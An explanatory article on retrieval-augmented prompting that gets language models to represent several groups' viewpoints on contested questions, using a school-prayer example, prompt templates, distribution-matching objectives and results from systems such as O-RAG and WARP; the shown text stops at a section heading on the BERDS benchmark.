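# Retrieval-augmented prompting for answers that represent several viewpoints

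## What the technique is and how its prompts are built

Retrieval-augmented prompting gets a language model to answer a contested question from the viewpoints of particular groups of people without training it further. It uses texts or ratings collected from those groups beforehand. When a question comes in, a search program finds the relevant items and copies them into the model's input, each labeled with the group it came from. The model then answers from that input.

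In this hypothetical example, the question is "Should public schools set aside time for prayer?" The store holds writings from an American association of evangelical parents and from a network of secular families, and the search returns four passages. The passages and the two answers that follow them are invented.

- Evangelical parents, text 1: "My kids can wear any slogan they like to school, but they hide their faith until the bus home. Five quiet minutes in the morning would be enough."
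- Evangelical parents, text 2: "I teach my son to pray. I don't want whoever has his class on Tuesday doing it for me."
- Secular families, text 3: "Nobody forces a nine-year-old to join in. She just notices that she's the only one still sitting down."
- Secular families, text 4: "If a pupil wants to say a prayer before a test, fine, she can do that now. A slot in the timetable is the school asking."

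| Default answer | Answer written from the four texts |
| --- | --- |
| This is a sensitive topic. Supporters of school prayer see it as an expression of religious freedom, while opponents worry about the separation of church and state. In the United States, pupils may pray on their own, but public schools may not organize prayer. Communities need to weigh these concerns respectfully. | The evangelical parents disagree among themselves. One wants five quiet minutes each morning, because pupils now hide their faith at school [1]. Another teaches prayer at home and objects to a teacher doing it [2]. The secular families oppose a slot in the timetable. They accept prayer that a pupil starts herself [4], but a child who stays seated stands out, they say, even when nobody forces her to join [3]. |

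The left-hand text is a *default answer*, which the model writes when the prompt contains no group material. It already names two sides, and Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, grant that some models produce such balanced-sounding summaries unaided. Retrieval adds particular people's reasons and a way to check them. The default answer pairs faith with support and secularism with opposition, so the father in text 2 doesn't fit it. In the right-hand answer, the bracketed number lets a reader go back to what he wrote. But that answer loses the legal position, because no stored text mentions it, and has nothing from Muslim or Jewish parents, because nobody collected their writings.

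Each of the two constituencies is a *belief group*, a set of people or texts that the designer treats as sharing an outlook, such as a party, a religious community or a school of thought. A stored text's *group label* is the tag that assigns it to a belief group. As Text 2 shows, the label identifies a text's source but not its position.

### Prompts, embeddings and examples

A *prompt* is all the input a model receives for one answer: the instructions, the question and any material the designer adds. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Every model has a limit on the number of tokens in a prompt, and providers usually charge by the token, so a designer with ten thousand letters from parents has to pick a few for each question.

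Most systems pick them with *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a piece of text, and the training of that model pushes texts on similar subjects towards similar lists. To compare two lists $u$ and $v$, the search program computes their *cosine similarity*,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. A score that ranks stored items for a given question is a *retrieval metric*, and cosine similarity is the common choice.

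A simplified example shows what the score measures. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers: how much the text concerns schools, how much it concerns religion, and whether it favours or opposes prayer time. The question gets (0.6, 0.8, 0), text 1 gets (0.6, 0.7, 0.1), text 4 gets (0.6, 0.7, −0.1), and a letter about school lunches gets (0.9, 0.1, 0). Texts 1 and 4 both score 0.99 against the question, and the lunch letter scores 0.68. But texts 1 and 4 also score 0.98 against each other, although their writers disagree. Real embeddings are much longer (those of Agrawal and colleagues have 1,024 numbers) and no single number has such a clear meaning, but the same problem occurs. Agrawal and colleagues point out that two documents with opposing views on a topic may share most of their vocabulary and have similar embeddings. A high score shows that a text is on the subject but gives little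 indication of which side it takes.

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system searches a store of material and a model writes from the results. The material can be arguments or *in-context examples*, which are sample questions with an answer or a rating for the model to follow. One such example might pair "Should a football coach lead the team in prayer?" with a reply that evangelical raters liked, so that the model answers a question about classroom prayer in the same manner. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. In *fine-tuning*, a developer changes them by continuing the training on a group's texts or ratings. Soft prompt-tuning leaves them unchanged but trains a few extra vectors that go in front of the prompt.

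*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, sorts methods by where information about people's preferences enters: the input, the learned parameters, or a rule that combines several outputs. Retrieval-augmented prompting puts this information in the input, and one of its two usual layouts also combines outputs.

The technique combines two earlier methods. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020 for tasks that depend on stored knowledge. In 2023 Xiaochuang Han described *in-context alignment*, which steers a model's behaviour with examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Researchers in both areas mostly assumed a single target, either the correct fact or the reply that people in general prefer. In 2024 researchers began to ask for several targets at once, and *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues,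 2024) adapted in-context alignment to groups whose norms differ.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

"Representing several viewpoints" can mean at least three things, which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define in *Position*. The distinction matters because a prompt that achieves one can fail badly at another.

*Overton pluralism* means that a model's single response to a question $x$ covers all the reasonable answers to it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a sizeable part of the population would agree with it. The set of reasonable answers is called the Overton window $W(x)$, a term from political science. On school prayer, a response that gave only "yes" and "no" would leave out part of $W(x)$ if many people want a minute of silence that isn't labelled religious, or prayer clubs after lessons.

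Somebody has to decide which views belong inside the window, such as whether to include compulsory prayer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, clustering their replies and then polling on which clusters are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. They also warn that a badly drawn window risks false balance, where a fringe view gets as much space as a common one. Stating how much support each view has would help, though they note that the models of the time were poor at this.

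In *steerable pluralism*, the model takes both $x$ and one specified view or group $a$ as input and must produce an answer that faithfully follows $a$. For the evangelical association, this means a reply that its members would accept as theirs, including the dissent in text 2. If a model warmly endorses teacher-led prayer as soon as the word "evangelical" enters the prompt, it has responded to the label and, by the evidence of the four texts, got the group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani therefore insist on testing whether the output moves closer to independent evidence about the group, because movement away from the default answer proves nothing by itself. Outputs for different groups should be nearly the same on questions where the groups hardly differ.

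*Distributional pluralism* asks for answers whose frequencies match those in a stated population. In the notation of Wu and Bodhwani,

$$P_M(y\mid x,g)\approx P_H(y\mid x,g),$$

where $P_M$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $P_H$ is the share of people in the population $g$ who give it. If 42% of the adults in a town want prayer time, about 42 of every 100 runs of the model should come out in favour. A single long answer, however fair, cannot meet this requirement, and it is unclear for many open questions what the human frequencies are. Simulating a survey is the natural use.

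A model can match a population's overall opinion and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these percentages still reports the correct overall figure of 50%, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

The three aims differ most visibly in how they treat minority positions. A position that 3% of people hold appears in an Overton-pluralistic answer if it falls within the window, makes up the whole answer when a user steers to it, and appears in 3 of 100 answers under distributional pluralism. Of the 38 entries in Wu and Bodhwani's classification, which covers the 29 works that met their stricter criteria, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only 4 Overton pluralism. The right-hand column of the school-prayer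 table shows this least-studied kind of answer, which presents several views side by side.

### From a store of texts to an answer

The designer first chooses what to store. The most direct material is opinion texts, such as letters, forum posts, reviews and lists of arguments. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) takes its texts from ProCon, a Britannica website whose staff compile pro and con arguments on 72 current topics. Such a source is well organized, and its editors have already checked the material. But it reduces every topic to two sides, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. The father in text 2 would be grouped under "con" with the secular families, and his reasons would be separated from his religion.

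Party manifestos are public, official statements of opinion, and it is clear which group each one represents. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that went online a few weeks before the German federal election of early 2025 and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer voters' questions from the parties' manifestos and other sources. A manifesto contains the positions a party chose to present to voters, which may differ from what its members think, and it leaves out many questions entirely.

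Another kind of evidence comes from a *scenario bank*, a store of questions, possible responses and individual people's ratings of those responses. For example, an entry on coach-led prayer could hold five replies, ranging from a polite refusal to a bare statement of facts to a firm recommendation, along with each person's rating of every reply from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues built a scenario bank for their system, SPICA. The ratings show how a group wants a chatbot to behave, including whether it should take a position at all, but they contain few of the group's own arguments.

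Another option is to retrieve value summaries, short profiles that condense a person's survey answers, such as "attends services weekly, trusts teachers, thinks moral education belongs to the family". ValuesRAG, a system for imitating survey answers, does this. A profile can bear on questions that no survey asked, perhaps including school prayer, but the model then has to guess a particular opinion from general values. The source of the profile also matters. Wu and Bodhwani think that an invented persona, even a plausible one, can't replace a sampled respondent.

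The next step is to add group labels. The cleanest labels come from writers or raters who state their own party or religious practice, or from the document itself, as with a manifesto. Where neither is available, a language model can assign them. Agrawal and colleagues used one to label posts from an online forum for shop owners. For each subject a post mentioned, the model extracted the sentiment and its intensity, along with the writer's sales bracket, years of experience and region. The researchers added these tags to the text before indexing so that the search could match on them. The procedure scales well, but any bias in the labelling model, such as reading a certain tone as religious, passes into every later answer. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully audit such effects.

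Indexing means cutting the documents into passages and computing an embedding for each. Passage length is a matter of judgment. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which extracts parties' positions from their 2024 manifestos, tried lengths of 750, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens. The extracted positions stayed the same apart from rare discrepancies, which the researchers settled by reading the passages. Agrawal and colleagues used passages of up to 4,000 tokens. They also split each document by subject, so that one embedding doesn't have to represent different attitudes to different subjects. A letter that praises prayer time and complains about the dress code would enter the index twice, once as positive about prayer time and once as negative about the dress code.

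When a question arrives, the simplest search ranks all passages in one pool and takes the best few. This can leave out a group that has few texts in the store. Suppose the store has 900 texts from secular families and 100 from evangelical parents, all equally relevant, and the system takes ten. On average one will come from evangelical parents, and about one time in three ($0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$) none will. To avoid this, the system can search each group's texts separately and take a fixed number from each, such as five.

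Retrieving a fixed number of texts per group guarantees that every group appears, but it also means that the choice of groups sets how much weight each view gets, which is easy to overlook. If the designer splits the evangelical parents into Baptists and Pentecostals, with five texts each, evangelical material doubles although nobody's opinion has changed. Wu and Bodhwani make this point about combining the outputs of several components with equal weights, and it also applies to filling a prompt. When a group has written nothing on the question, the search still fills the quota with that group's least irrelevant passages, and the model may build a position out of them.

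Tests of a closely related method give an estimate of how much this last problem lowers accuracy. In *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, Chalkidis (2024) had Mixtral, an open model released in December 2023, predict whether European parties would agree with statements from a voting-advice questionnaire. Each question covered one party, so the experiment tests predicted stances, not written answers that represent several views. The model was right 82% of the time with no added material. Web search added about 3 points, and passages hand-picked by political experts brought accuracy to 91%. For the seven parties organized at European level, Chalkidis also tried restricting the search to manifestos, but this gained only 1.5 points over web search, and the retrieved paragraphs were not always very relevant. Finding the right passages was therefore harder than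 using them, at least with the search tools of 2024.

Another approach changes the search query. *DIVERGE* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model an answer and asks for one question that the answer would fit, which the system then uses for its search. For school prayer, an answer about the child who stays seated might yield "How does organized prayer affect pupils who don't take part?", which will find material that the original wording would miss. This approach needs no group labels, but it can only search for viewpoints that the model has already drafted.

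The retrieved items then go into the prompt, numbered so that the answer can cite them, separated by blank lines so that they do not run together, and labeled by group. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of models that report parties' positions, numbers its passages this way. Its template also includes an instruction to say so if the passages hold no answer, and a fixed phrase fills the empty slot when the search finds nothing. Without the instruction and the fixed phrase, a model could fall back on its default answer and attribute it to a party.

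In the last step, the model writes the answer. Chang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error at this step. A *hallucination* is an argument in the answer that none of the retrieved texts contains, and a *coverage error* is a retrieved argument that the answer omits. In their experiment, about a fifth of the responses had some error of this kind at the setting with more randomness. The model also made stranger errors, such as presenting an argument as support for the opposite side. Their system only resembled retrieval-augmented prompting, since they had adapted the model (Google's LaMDA, from 2022) by soft prompt-tuning on 80 sample answers. The error rate is therefore weak evidence about current models that work from a plain prompt, though the two categories are still useful.

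### One prompt with labelled blocks, or one call per group

Designers arrange the material in two main ways. They can put every group's texts into one prompt, in labelled blocks, and ask for one answer. A short template for this would be:

```
Question: {question}

Texts from {group A}:
[1] {text}
[2] {text}

Texts from {group B}:
[3] {text}
[4] {text}

Write one answer that sets out every position in these texts.
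Name the group and cite the text number for each claim.
If members of a group disagree, report the disagreement.
Add no argument that the texts do not contain.
```

This layout supports Overton pluralism, but only across the viewpoints the search returned. Chang and colleagues used a version of it. Their prompt lists the user's question, the topic, a block of arguments in favour and a block against, and the model fills in two fields, an opening sentence and the body of a neutral response. Having all the texts in one prompt lets the model relate them to each other. For example, the secular parent's remark that pupils can already pray on their own (text 4) bears directly on the complaint in text 1, so a good answer can put the two together. Having them in one prompt also makes it easy for the model to treat an argument from one block as part of the other.

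The alternative is to run the model once for each group, with only that group's texts in the prompt, and then to run it again on the results:

```
CALL FOR EACH GROUP
Question: {question}
Texts from {group}:
[1] {text}
[2] {text}
State this group's position and its reasons, from these texts only.
If the texts do not address the question, write "no position found".
```

MERGING CALL
Question: {question}
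Position of {group A}: {result of the call for A}
Position of {group B}: {result of the call for B}
Combine these into one answer. Keep each reason with its group.
Do not add, drop or soften a position.
```

Each separate call attempts steerable pluralism, and a user who wants only the evangelical parents' view can stop there. The merging call combines the outputs into an Overton-pluralistic answer. Separate calls prevent one group's texts from influencing how the model writes the other group's position. But the merging call works from summaries, so anything a summary omits (most likely the father in text 2) is lost. Repeating the question and instructions for every group also uses more tokens.

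Published systems tend to implement half of this layout. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* makes a separate call for each party but does not merge the answers. Its prompt casts the model as the party's official director, supplies the government programme, and allows only three answers: 1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement, or 2 if the document leaves the position unknown. *Polistemics* defines a task in which a model compares two parties, but evaluates only the single-party task. Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026) include the merging step in *AutoJourn*, a system that turns online discussions into news articles. It summarises the views that agree with a statement and those that disagree, then writes a merged summary under instructions to represent both equally, remove emotionally charged phrases and keep evidence from each side. It groups views by stance rather than by community,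 and retrieval is optional. In their tests, the version with retrieval produced slightly less varied opinions than the prompt alone, so they left retrieval out of their public demonstration, and AutoJourn does not provide evidence for using it.

Some instructions in such prompts conflict with the goal of representing several viewpoints. An instruction to remove charged language makes the answer read more smoothly, but it also weakens "the only one still sitting down", which is the parent's argument. The merging template given here therefore includes an instruction not to soften a position. *DIVERGE* has a more defensible restriction in its prompt for rewriting an answer from a given perspective. The rewrite may not add factual claims beyond those the original answer implies.

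Neither layout delivers distributional pluralism by itself. Five texts per group contain no information about how many people each group has, or how its members divide. For that the designer needs outside figures and a calculation after the model has run. The separate calls can supply the model's estimate $P_g(y\mid x)$ of how group $g$ would answer, for instance by asking for a bare yes or no many times over, and the estimates then combine with weights $w_g$ that give each group's share of the population:

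$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_g w_g\,P_g(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the town consists only of evangelical parents (30%) and secular families (70%), and the calls give 80% support for prayer time in the first group and 25% in the second. Support across the town is then $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.25=0.415$, or about 42%. Using five texts from each side invites equal weighting, which would give 52.5% and wrongly indicate majority support. The calculation is valid only if every resident belongs to exactly one group, and churchgoing parents who want the school to stay out of religion will not always fit that condition.

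## Theory of what to retrieve when no single answer is right

Taking five texts from each belief group doesn't settle which five to take. If secular families have written 900 letters about school prayer, the search program needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule, which is to take the texts with the highest cosine similarity first, comes from work on factual questions. Agrawal and colleagues examined 36 datasets for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation and found only one whose task is to synthesise opinions. Two others, including BERDS, check whether a search finds several perspectives. Agrawal and colleagues argue that questions of opinion need a different aim, which they write as a formula and partly test.

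### Uncertainty about facts and disagreement between people

Suppose a parent asks when the school board will vote on prayer time. Each additional document should bring the answer closer to one date, and if two documents give different dates, at least one is wrong. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and evidence reduces it. If the parent instead asks what other parents think of prayer time, the documents differ because parents hold different views. This variation is *aleatoric*, meaning that it remains however much one knows.

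Agrawal and colleagues express the difference with a posterior distribution $P(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$, the probability of each possible state $\theta$ given the corpus $\mathcal D$, the whole collection of stored texts. As the corpus grows,

$$P(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\to\delta(\theta-\theta^*)\ \text{for facts},\qquad P(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\to P_{\text{pop}}(\theta)\ \text{for opinions}.$$

All the probability ends up on the one true state $\theta^*$ when the question is factual, but when it asks for an opinion, the probability is spread over the positions in proportion to how many people in the population hold each one.

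The formula for opinions combines two kinds of uncertainty. After ten letters, nobody can tell whether 30% or 55% of the town wants prayer time. After thousands of replies from a fair sample, we know the figure is about 42%. That part of the uncertainty was epistemic, so more data reduced it, but the disagreement between the 42% and the 58% remains. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge both parts and advise learning the split as accurately as possible, then keeping it in the answer.

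They describe ordinary retrieval as a search for texts that lower the *entropy* of the answer, a measure of how widely probability is spread across possible answers. This is an idealisation, since a retriever that ranks by cosine similarity never computes entropy. But it shows why ordinary retrieval can fail when people disagree, because ten letters that all oppose prayer time would greatly lower the entropy while misrepresenting the town's views.

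Their first alternative adds a bonus for entropy to discourage artificial consensus. But if 95% of parents agree, a large enough bonus favours an answer that reports more disagreement than exists. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a concentrated distribution may be appropriate when people strongly agree. Agrawal and colleagues' final objective has no entropy term and uses distance from the population instead.

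### Wasserstein distance

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share moved times the distance it moves. For example, three positions on prayer time can be scored as −1 for against, 0 for undecided and +1 for in favour.

| | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Retrieved texts | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

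The retrieved texts have 0.3 too much at −1. Moving 0.1 of it one step to 0 and the other 0.2 two steps to +1 gives the corpus shares, so the distance is $0.1\times1+0.2\times2=0.5$. On an ordered scale there is a shortcut that avoids searching for the cheapest moves. With $F_P$ and $F_Q$ for the running totals of the shares and $\Delta s$ for the step between positions,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\lvert F_P(s_i)-F_Q(s_i)\rvert\,\Delta s .$$

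The running totals are 0.5 and 0.7 for the corpus and 0.8 and 0.9 for the retrieved texts. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, which again add up to 0.5.

Unlike many other measures, the Wasserstein distance depends on the order of the positions. For example, two retrieved sets might both leave out the supporters. In the first, undecided letters take their place, so the shares of opponents, undecided letters and supporters are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the second, opponents take their place, and the shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, is 0.3 for both sets. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

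Agrawal and colleagues choose it for a different reason. They say it remains well defined when two distributions have no position in common, while Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence do not. They are right about Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can become infinite, but Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite, so the treatment of order is the better argument.

### Coverage, fidelity and fairness

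The full objective is a sum that the system should make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal L= W_2(P_{\text{pop}},\hat P_{\mathcal R})+\alpha\,W_2(P_{\text{pop}},P_{\text{reader}})+\beta\,\max_{g\in G}\Delta_g .$$

$W_2$ is a version of the distance that squares the length of each move, so long moves count for more, and then takes the square root of the total. It is $\sqrt{0.7}\approx0.84$ for the table of three positions. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be any positive numbers.

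The *coverage* term compares the population's opinions with those in the retrieved texts, $\hat P_{\mathcal R}$, where each of $k$ texts counts for $1/k$.

The *fidelity* term replaces the retrieved texts with $P_{\text{reader}}$, the distribution of opinion that a reader would infer from the finished answer. This distribution can differ from the one in the retrieved texts. For example, if a prompt contains four letters in favour and six against, but the answer gives the supporters half a sentence, its readers will think that nearly everybody objects.

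For *fairness*, $\Delta_g$ is the distance between the opinions of group $g$ in the population and the opinions in the texts retrieved from that group. The formula takes the largest $\Delta_g$, so representing most groups accurately cannot make up for misrepresenting one. Agrawal and colleagues have demographic groups in mind, but the definition works equally well for belief groups.

This last term is meant to prevent exclusion, but if the search returns nothing from Pentecostal parents, there is no distribution of retrieved Pentecostal opinion to compare, and $\Delta_g$ has no value. A designer would need an additional rule, such as a minimum number of texts per group.

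Agrawal and colleagues say that minimising the objective directly would take too much computation with current retrieval systems. Their own system approximates only the coverage term.

### O-RAG on seller forums and hotel reviews

That system, Opinion-Aware RAG (O-RAG), changes the index but not the search. Before indexing, a language model splits each document by subject and attaches the opinion and author tags described earlier. Agrawal and colleagues built a second index from the same documents without this step and ran the same questions against both.

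The forum data covered six months of posts by about 8,000 sellers, with 48 questions on four subjects. The hotel data had 6,256 reviews of three hotels and 57 questions. Agrawal and colleagues scored sentiment from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive) in steps of 10 and measured $W_1$ between the sentiment distributions of the whole corpus and the 20 texts retrieved for a question.

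| Source | Plain index | O-RAG | Fall in distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller forums | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Silverton, Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Ambassador, Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Ala Moana, Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

All four distances fell, but the remaining error is large. At the Ambassador, the average text would still have to move almost one and a half steps along the scale. The forum result also seems less secure than the others. Agrawal and colleagues report statistical significance for it with 10, 40 and 60 retrieved texts, but not with the 20 in the table. They tested only subjects that divided opinion, which they admit may overstate the gains.

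Part of the improvement came from finding more texts on the right subject. On the forums, the share of retrieved texts that mentioned the subject of the question rose from 24.8% to 35.4%. Splitting documents by subject may account for much of this, and it requires no opinion tags. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, the standard deviation of sentiment was 9.12 with the plain index, 13.1 with splitting alone, and 11.56 with splitting plus tags. With Mistral Large, adding tags to splitting increased the spread from 7.37 to 8.11. This comparison measured spread, not distance, so it can't show how much the tags contribute to a representative selection.

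For the written answers, five annotators compared 48 pairs from the forum questions without knowing which index each answer used. They preferred the O-RAG answer in 79.2% of pairs (95% confidence interval 65.0% to 89.5%). The annotators were colleagues of the researchers and were told to pick the answer that better reflected a diverse and holistic range of opinions. This instruction favours answers that sound varied, so an answer that gave half its space to a view with a 5% share could win while scoring badly on the fidelity term. Agrawal and colleagues did not test what proportions readers inferred from the answers.

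The texts retrieved by O-RAG represented the range of sentiment better but, unexpectedly, covered a narrower range of sellers. The share of sellers' revenue bands (categories of business size) that appeared at least once among the retrieved texts fell from 78.3% to 68.1%, and the share of experience levels fell from 81.2% to 75.6%.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the plain index's wider set of authors to the many irrelevant posts it returned. Among posts that mentioned the subject, O-RAG covered more revenue bands (47.0% against 42.9%) and more experience levels (53.3% against 40.5%). The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because O-RAG had 340 such posts and the plain index had 238. That is about seven per question against five, and seven posts will tend to cover more bands than five by chance alone. Coverage also doesn't measure $\Delta_g$, since a band counts as covered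 even if its one retrieved post is atypical.

### Choosing texts by their distance from the corpus

O-RAG's search does not check whether the selected texts together have the right distribution. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, adds that check. For a question about hotel breakfasts, its main method fetches 200 candidates, removes those about other subjects, then selects texts one at a time. At each step it adds the text that brings the selection closest to the corpus in $W_1$, breaking ties by relevance.

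On hotel reviews from Yelp, the distance fell 80%, from 13.60 with ordinary retrieval to 2.76. Over half of that drop came from removing off-topic reviews, which alone lowered the distance to 7.38. When Thakur and colleagues ran the same procedure with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores order, the distance was 3.00. On these data, aiming at a distribution therefore mattered much more than the choice of metric.

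The seller forums had too few posts on each subject for this method, so the variant recommended for them doesn't remove off-topic posts. It weighs relevance against distance, much as maximal marginal relevance (a re-ranking method) weighs relevance against redundancy. The distance fell by 43%, from 10.33 to 5.86. But a low distance is of little use unless the posts are on topic, and only 44.6% of the selected posts were about the subject of the question.

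Choosing the on-topic texts with the smallest possible distance can still leave out a minority. Suppose 3% of the letters in a corpus favour compulsory prayer (+1) and 97% oppose it (−1). A selection of ten letters has a distance of $0.03\times2=0.06$ if it includes no supporter and $0.07\times2=0.14$ if it includes one, so the method includes none. With twenty letters it would include one, since 5% is nearer to 3% than zero is. Wu and Bodhwani describe the same weakness in predicted survey answers: a prediction of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 has a total variation distance of only 0.1 from a true split of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, yet it gives no support to an answer that one person in ten chose.

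For Overton pluralism, therefore, a designer needs at least one text for every position in the window, even if this increases the distance. Thakur and colleagues found that results depended on the aim when they had five language models compare answers written from five texts. When the models were told to reward correct proportions, they preferred the distance-minimising method to ordinary retrieval in 34% of comparisons, and preferred a method that spreads texts over the sentiment scale to ordinary retrieval in 26%, with many ties. When they were told to reward the number of distinct viewpoints, the figures were 38% and 35%, so the distance-minimising method's lead fell from eight percentage points to three.

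### Who wrote the corpus

All these distances are measured from a corpus. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the population's opinions from the stored texts and list this as an assumption that may fail. The error can be large. Suppose supporters in the town where 42% of adults want prayer time are three times as likely as opponents to write a letter. Supporters then account for $0.42\times3/(0.42\times3+0.58)$ of the letters, or about 68%. A selection that perfectly matches the letters would overstate support in the town by about 26 percentage points.

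Thakur and colleagues warn that people with strong experiences write more reviews, that some people never write any, and that faithfully matching such a sample can make it seem more authoritative than it is. They did rule out the possibility that the language model's sentiment labels had produced the gains. They show that the distance on Yelp must have fallen by at least 47% when the target is computed from reviewers' own star ratings. But the star ratings come from the same reviewers, so this confirms the labels but doesn't address who writes reviews.

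The same weakness affects Agrawal and colleagues' reply to critics who fear that such a system will amplify fringe views, which is that it represents each view in proportion to its prevalence. In practice that means prevalence in the corpus, which an organised campaign can change by posting a few hundred messages. The remedy is a target from outside the corpus, such as a survey. WARP's selection step can use one without modification, but someone must already have run a survey on the question.

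### Equal shares and population shares

An outside survey also supplies the weights for combining groups. The weighted sum given earlier weights each group's answers by its share $w_g$ of the population. Wu and Bodhwani let that share vary with the question. A poll of all adults and a poll of parents need different weights even in the same town.

Equal shares replace every $w_g$ with $1/K$ for $K$ groups, so both the result and the mix of texts in a prompt depend on how the designer draws the groups. In the earlier example, evangelical parents were 30% of the town with 80% support for prayer time, and secular families were 70% with 25% support. Equal shares gave 52.5%. If the designer splits the evangelical parents into Baptists and Pentecostals who hold the same views, equal shares give $(0.8+0.8+0.25)/3$, or about 62%, because evangelical views count twice as much relative to secular ones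 as before. With population shares the split has no effect, because the two new groups divide the 30% between them and the total stays at 41.5%.

Population shares are not always the right basis for choosing what to retrieve. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish estimating how common each view is, which needs justified population weights, from helping people deliberate, which may be a reason to emphasize neglected views. Retrieving five texts per group suits deliberation, as long as nobody assumes the proportions in the prompt match those in the town.

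Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues discuss the same choice for image search in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (2024). They cite a finding that in 2015 women made up 10% of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO", when 28% of chief executives in the United States were women. Equal representation would aim for 50% and proportional representation for 28%. They add that the results will inherit any bias in the reference population.

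They also show that balance on one attribute at a time can hide a missing combination. Ten letters may include five from evangelical parents and five from secular ones, and five from mothers and five from fathers, while every evangelical letter comes from a mother. The father who teaches his son to pray at home would then have no counterpart in the prompt. To detect such cases, Oesterling and colleagues take the worst error over a whole family $\mathcal C$ of group definitions, including combinations:

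$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\left|\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}c(x_i)-\mathbb E_Q[c(X)]\right|.$$

If $c(x)$ is 1 for a text by an evangelical father and 0 for any other, the formula compares the share of such texts among the $k$ retrieved items with their share in the reference population $Q$. The number of combinations like "evangelical" and "father" grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so a prompt with ten texts soon can't include them all.

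The weights for combinations are hard to obtain as well, because public statistics often give each attribute separately. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), a related method that has a model generate perspectives for demographic groups and then combines its predictions, multiplies the separate shares. If 30% of a town's parents are evangelical and half are fathers, it would estimate that 15% of the parents are evangelical fathers. This is correct only if religion and sex are unrelated among those parents, and the paper describes its results as approximate.

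### A correct total with both groups reversed

A model can give each answer the correct weight for the whole population and still misrepresent the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size say yes, but the model swaps the two figures. The total variation distance is then zero for the population and 0.6 for each group.

The same can happen to a prompt. Suppose the search retrieves five letters from evangelical parents and five from secular parents. Four of the evangelical letters should favour prayer time, but only one does. One of the secular letters should favour it, but four do. The prompt still has five letters on each side, so the coverage term in the objective of Agrawal and colleagues is zero, yet an answer written from it would tell readers that most evangelical parents oppose prayer in school. Of the two terms that concern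 retrieval, only the fairness term reflects the error. Such a complete reversal is unlikely, and Wu and Bodhwani offer it only as a mathematical possibility. In a milder case, both groups appear evenly divided, so the total is still 50% but each group is off by 30 points.

The mistake becomes visible when the weights change. In a town where the yes-leaning group is 30% of the population, true support is $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38$. The model with the groups reversed predicts $0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.8=0.62$, which is wrongly a majority.

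A designer has to compare each group with evidence about that group, and small samples limit how narrowly the groups can be defined. If a survey reached only 25 evangelical parents and 80% of them said yes, the margin of error is about 16 points either way. Splitting them into Baptists and Pentecostals would widen the margin for each group.

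## Benchmarks of whether search returns more than one side

Comparing retrieved texts with survey figures works only for questions that somebody has polled. An easier check is *perspective coverage*, the share of views from a list of known views on a question that appear in the retrieved texts. It suits Overton pluralism because a view that 3% of people hold counts as much as one that 60% hold.

*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) introduces BERDS, a benchmark built on this idea. It contains 3,208 contentious questions with an average of 2.3 views each. The questions come in roughly equal parts from a dataset of opposing arguments, the debate website Kialo, and Pew surveys of American opinion. GPT-4 turned this material into plain questions and wrote out most of the views. A hypothetical entry on school prayer would list the views "Public schools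 should set aside time for prayer" and "Public schools should not set aside time for prayer".

Nearly every question in BERDS has two views, one for and one against. Like ProCon's lists, BERDS would therefore put the father in text 2 on the same side as the secular families. Chen and Choi leave finer distinctions, such as people's reasons for a position, to future work. BERDS also has no group labels, and it tests only the search step, for a system that ranks all its texts in one pool.

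### How BERDS scores a search

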